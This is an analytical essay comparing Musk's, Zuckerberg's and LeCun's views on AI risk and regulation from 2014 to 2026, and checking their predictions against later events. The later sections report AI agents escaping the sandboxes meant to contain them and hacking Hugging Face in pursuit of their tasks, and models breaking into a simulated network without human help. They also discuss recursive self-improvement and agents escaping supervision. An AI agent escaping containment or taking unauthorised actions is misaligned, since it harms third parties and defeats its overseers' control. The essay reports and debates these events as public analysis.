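Walsh did want governments to start regulating AI immediately, but he meant "the stupid AI we have today". He worried about biased algorithms, weapons that would leave life-and-death decisions to crude software, the loss of privacy as technology companies gathered personal and medical data, and the distortion of political debate online. Two other researchers had similar worries, according to ITPro's *Musk slams Zuckerberg for his "limited" understanding of AI* (2017). David Ha of Google Brain feared that people would use machine learning to "mask unethical human activities". François Chollet, who created a popular programming tool for neural networks, thought the greatest threat was mass control of the population through armies of propaganda bots.

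Some critics also thought Musk was a strange person to give the warning. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* records a comment by Ryan Calo, who worked on robotics policy at the University of Washington, that a person had already died in a self-driving car that Musk had built. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the same university, told Wired that many experts had tried to teach Musk the difference between real and imaginary dangers, but "none of it has made a dent".

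These critics were answering Musk, but much of what they said applied at least as well to Zuckerberg. Facebook had two billion users and used AI to help choose what they read. Walsh said he would be immensely worried for society if some of the giants "like Google and Facebook" had not been broken up within twenty years. Zuckerberg's two main examples in the video, cars and medicine, had little to do with Facebook's core business. His post on Tuesday did mention the news feed, but as something that better AI would improve. Musk had come closer to Chollet's worry with his example of an AI that used fake news to start a war.

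In April 2018, Zuckerberg spent two days before Congress, where members questioned him about data privacy and Facebook's part in spreading misinformation before the 2016 election. He said Facebook would rely on AI to help fix the damage. But he admitted that many of its AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand", and said this would be a central question for the next decade and beyond.

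Metz treats the admission as a sign that the industry was moving towards Musk's view. That is a little generous to Musk, because Zuckerberg was talking about narrow systems already in use, and a program can be hard to understand without being dangerous. But the admission does weaken what Zuckerberg had told viewers from his backyard nine months earlier, that developers need to be careful about how they build AI. Being careful with a system is difficult when nobody can say how it reaches its decisions.

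### The argument after 2018

LeCun and Musk were still arguing about regulation in May 2024 on X, formerly Twitter, which Musk now owned. By then Musk had also founded his own AI company, xAI. LeCun wrote that it was too early to worry about AI as an existential risk, and even earlier to regulate it on those grounds. Musk laughed at this and told him, in effect, to expect regulation anyway, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Laughs As Meta's Chief AI Scientist Thinks It's 'Too Early'*. LeCun's position had hardly changed since his comparison with 1870, and he had still not said what would make it time to regulate.

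In 2023, Zuckerberg and Musk talked of settling their differences in a cage fight, which never took place. Zuckerberg's later statements about AI were aimed at other people. On 23 July 2026, nine years to the day after the backyard video, he published a Facebook post setting out his optimistic view of AI, along with an advertisement accusing unnamed people of spreading fear. *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (Axios, 2026) quotes the advertisement: "Call us optimists, call us dreamers." Zuckerberg followed the post with a longer letter, and the technology newsletter Sources took both as a response to the public's worsening view of AI, and especially to warnings about job losses from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In the letter, he called unequal power the main danger and argued for putting AI in the hands of many people instead of a few.

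## Did their later conduct and predictions bear out what they said?

### Musk: warning and building

A few weeks after the dinner, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers to work on Tesla's self-driving cars. Metz mentions the call as part of Musk's complicated history with AI. The call was consistent with Musk's fears, since a driving program is narrow AI and he feared something more general. It also suggests that he still respected LeCun's judgement of people.

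Musk's later actions fitted his warnings well. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks, which later organised the Asilomar meeting. That year he also helped found OpenAI, with the explicit goal of creating superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control. At Asilomar he said, "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending." If he believed that, refusing to build superintelligence would only leave the job to someone else. He also thought people would need a direct connection between their brains and machines to live alongside superintelligence, and a few months after the meeting he unveiled Neuralink, a start-up that aimed to make one.

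Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The labs did not stop. Musk registered his own AI company, xAI, that same March and announced it in July.

By 2026 xAI was part of SpaceX and was losing ground. In August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) cites a report by The Information, based on five anonymous insiders, that Musk told Cursor's staff xAI had "fallen behind" and that he was not used to losing.

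On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because recursive self-improvement might outrun their ability to control the models. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both backed the call the same day, according to Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. The headline of Bates (2026), *'Dario is right'*, quotes Musk's endorsement. Three days later, Fortune reported that Musk was living in a trailer at xAI's Memphis data centre to oversee the company's biggest expansion yet (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk, the world’s richest man, says he’s living in an Airstream*). On 25 September, he listed the company's computing clusters on X and said he aimed for it to join the industry's leaders within six months, according to *马斯克秀SpaceXAI公司AI算力，目标6个月跻身行业领先* (2026), from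 the Chinese technology site IT之家.

These actions are compatible with sincere worry. Musk had told the governors in 2017 that competition kept any company from pausing alone. On that view, a lab that stops by itself loses its influence and changes little, but a rule for everyone might help, so someone could sincerely support such a rule while continuing to compete.

They are also what an ordinary competitor would do. A slowdown among the leaders helps whoever is behind, and Musk had reportedly told his staff a month earlier that xAI was behind. He was also making money from the race. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month after technical problems in connecting it to its other sites.

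Musk's earlier record is better evidence of his sincerity, because the 2015 donation cost him money and gave him no product to sell. Since 2023 his conduct has been hard to distinguish from a rival's. If xAI accepted a burdensome limit that its competitors had refused, that would be stronger evidence that he was building AI to make it safer than a six-month target for catching up.

OpenAI's history also counts against the plan to control superintelligence by building it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the environments meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Musk had helped found OpenAI to prevent a loss of control, but by then he had no say in how it was run.

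### Zuckerberg: from far-fetched to "the next few years"

In 2016 Zuckerberg thought the idea of AI as a huge danger was far-fetched. In 2025 he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) reported a $14.3 billion deal with the data company Scale AI that brought in its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead the effort. It also reported offers of hundreds of millions of dollars to researchers at rival labs. In a blog post that July, Zuckerberg acknowledged that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns".

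Zuckerberg conceded far more in *The Future is for Everyone*, a long Meta letter he published on 10 August 2026. He expected people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years" and devoted a section to existential risk. He accepted that AI might gain enough power to endanger humanity and that people had to keep control of it.

Zuckerberg also wrote about recursive self-improvement, which Musk had raised in the weeks before the dinner. He wrote that a self-improving system might find ways to get 100 times more intelligence out of the same electricity, and concluded that a system with a fraction of the world's computing power could outweigh everyone else combined and become "the singular superintelligence we fear". He did not calculate the fraction, but if nobody else had made the same gains, it would be about 1%. A system running on a share *f* of the world's computing power would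 have the equivalent of 100*f*, against 1 − *f* for everyone else, and would pull ahead once *f* passed 1/101.

He accepted a version of Musk's argument about competition, writing that any lab would fall behind if it did not give its AI substantial computing power to improve itself.

Zuckerberg still didn't think the answer was to slow down. He thought researchers couldn't make one superintelligence that was good for everybody, however much time they had, because people want conflicting things. He wanted a balance of power in which billions of people have their own agents and the agents check one another. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks other people were discussing. In the letter, he warned that slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead.

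This is a reasonable answer to the danger of a person or government monopolising AI. In his example, a superintelligent lawyer would make the courts unfair if only one person had one and fairer if everybody did. But the example assumes that each lawyer works for its client, and Musk worried that it might not. Zuckerberg replied that people would not adopt agents they did not trust, so the labs would have solved the problem by the time billions of people relied on them. That does not follow, because everyday use can show people whether an agent orders the right groceries, but it shows them little about what the agent would do given a chance to escape supervision.

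His figures also weaken the case for his remedy. He wanted labs to commit "the significant majority" of computing power to people's own goals and use the rest to stay competitive in self-improvement. But if a system with about 1% of computing power can outweigh everyone else, committing a majority to people's goals is not enough to maintain a balance. The balance would then depend on several labs making the same gains at about the same time, which he mentioned as a possibility but could not promise.

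On 15 September, three days after the 2026 slowdown call, Zuckerberg (2026) posted on X that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. He argued that customers would reject agents that did not do what they asked, and that labs faced "significant liability" if their models caused harm. He wrote that Meta had held back its agent Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking everyone else to do the same. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, described his position as close to that of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who thought companies should pause if a product was unsafe but otherwise "run as fast as they can".

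Staying out may have had a legal advantage. On 18 September, four consumers sued several of Meta's rivals in San Francisco, alleging that the push for a slowdown was an agreement to hold back better products. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, noted that their case closely matched Zuckerberg's reasoning. But Zuckerberg had posted before they filed, and he did not mention competition law.

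The delay to Muse shows that these incentives sometimes work. They work best when the harm falls on customers who can see what went wrong. OpenAI also had customers and lawyers, but its agents still attacked another company. Liability is also limited because a firm cannot pay more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue it after an existential catastrophe.

Meta's AI chief, Wang, sounded more worried than Zuckerberg. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, which he had worked out with the company's model Claude. Wang then wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He did not think this path was inevitable, and he defended Zuckerberg's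 record on safety. The same day, Musk wrote that SpaceX would be using "a lot of" superintelligence in future.

Zuckerberg had therefore changed his mind about how near superintelligence was and, to some extent, about whether it could be dangerous. He had not changed his mind about how to make a technology safe. On the risk that AI might help someone build a biological weapon, he proposed changing strategy if harmful examples began to appear. He had said much the same about aeroplanes in 2016.

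### LeCun: "totally preventable"

LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs in Paris. The company builds world models, systems meant to learn how their surroundings behave and predict what happens next. It raised $1 billion on the bet that the large language models behind today's chatbots are the wrong approach. That gives LeCun a commercial reason to play down his competitors' systems. Constantin (2026) pointed this out in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, when LeCun called Musk's company "kind of a failure". But LeCun held the same views on AI risk long before he had a start-up to promote.

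In an interview published on 1 October 2026, LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The article's headline, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), combines two of his answers. In the article itself, "zero concerns" refers to the recent incidents with AI agents. He thought those were "totally preventable" and blamed the labs, saying the sandboxes (closed environments for running software safely) that were supposed to contain the agents were "leaky and horribly designed". He also called Amodei "deluded".

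LeCun's explanation fits part of what he had argued for years. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which can be true without their wanting to dominate anyone.

But this is close to what Musk meant in 2016 when he said the danger was a machine following the will of whoever set its utility function. It is also close to Hinton's position. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes Hinton's view that AI systems mainly care about achieving "whatever goal you give them", and that they may derive subgoals that make them want to get rid of people. The July attack fell far short of that, but it does show that agents can do serious, unauthorised things in pursuit of a task even if nobody has built in a will to dominate.

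LeCun's other reassurance, from 2016, was that people would have to be "very stupid" to let an AI catastrophe happen. That may be true, but it became less reassuring ten years later, when he accused many of the leading labs of not understanding basic cybersecurity.

He repeated his position in Seoul on 12 October, calling an AI takeover science fiction and opposing a slowdown in development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that building AI was safer than building jet aircraft if developers set proper safety standards, and that AI would improve gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule people. He also said that current AI only reproduced what people already knew, "except" in mathematics and software development. Software matters most for recursive self-improvement because AI systems are themselves software.

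LeCun has been the most consistent of the three, but his view has changed. In May 2014 he said existential risk was something "we have to take very seriously". By 2026, when AI was far more capable, he was less worried.

### How the predictions turned out

In his deleted comment, Musk put "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most, and the ten years ended in November 2024. He never defined the phrase. He had excluded narrow AI and was writing about superintelligences that might escape into the internet, so a fair test would be whether a general AI system had escaped its makers' control and killed people or done damage on the scale of a major disaster. Nothing of the kind had happened by the deadline.

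Musk's comment failed as a dated forecast. People did die in cars using Tesla's self-driving technology, in May 2016 and March 2018, but that was narrow AI, and his own company had made it. He might have meant only that there would be a *risk* of something dangerous within ten years, but no event, or absence of one, could prove that wrong, so he should not get credit for it.

Musk's prediction may still turn out to have been less wrong than LeCun's 2016 statement that any AI apocalypse was decades away. The Hugging Face attack came twenty months after Musk's deadline and resembled a small part of what he had described, in that AI systems escaped from a company that believed it could contain them. But it was a security breach, not a catastrophe. LeCun's forecast covers many more years and could still prove wrong.

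Musk did better on the speed of progress, which he had called "close to exponential". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete in half of attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), published in November, METR put this at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for the public models of late 2026. It found that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months, and growth with a steady doubling time is exponential. The comparison is imperfect because METR had to add harder tasks along the way. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

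METR's tasks are mostly software work, so its results do not show that AI is improving at this rate in everything. They also do not cover 2014, but they are relevant to two of LeCun's arguments. He had warned that the start of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and METR's trend had not yet flattened. Progress may also be gradual, as he expected, without being reassuring, because a quantity that doubles every few months can grow smoothly and still leave people little time to react.

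LeCun's poorest prediction was about Go. In January 2016 he doubted that any program could yet beat a professional, but AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Other leading researchers misjudged the game too, thinking such a program was another decade away.

In 2023 LeCun expected people to largely abandon language models within a few years. At the end of 2026 this looks wrong. Companies are paying billions of dollars for the computers that run these models, and Meta has built its own agent since he left. In his defence, a generous reading of "a few years" would give him until about 2028, and developers now add a great deal of trial-and-error training to the text prediction he was criticising. Still, they have extended language models, not replaced them. He could be right that world models will eventually do better, but that is a separate question.

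Zuckerberg's clearest prediction has held up so far. In January 2016 he said that disaster from widespread disease was much more likely than disaster from AI, and four years later covid-19 began to kill millions of people. AI has caused no comparable disaster. This is only modest support for him, because epidemics have always been common and Musk was worried about an unprecedented disaster that humanity might not survive.

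These scores don't settle whether machines will turn on people, since a very capable system can still do what its owners want. But capability does affect whether LeCun's remedy of better sandboxes will work. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. A sandbox has to contain systems with skills like these, so its designers have to find its flaws before the systems do.
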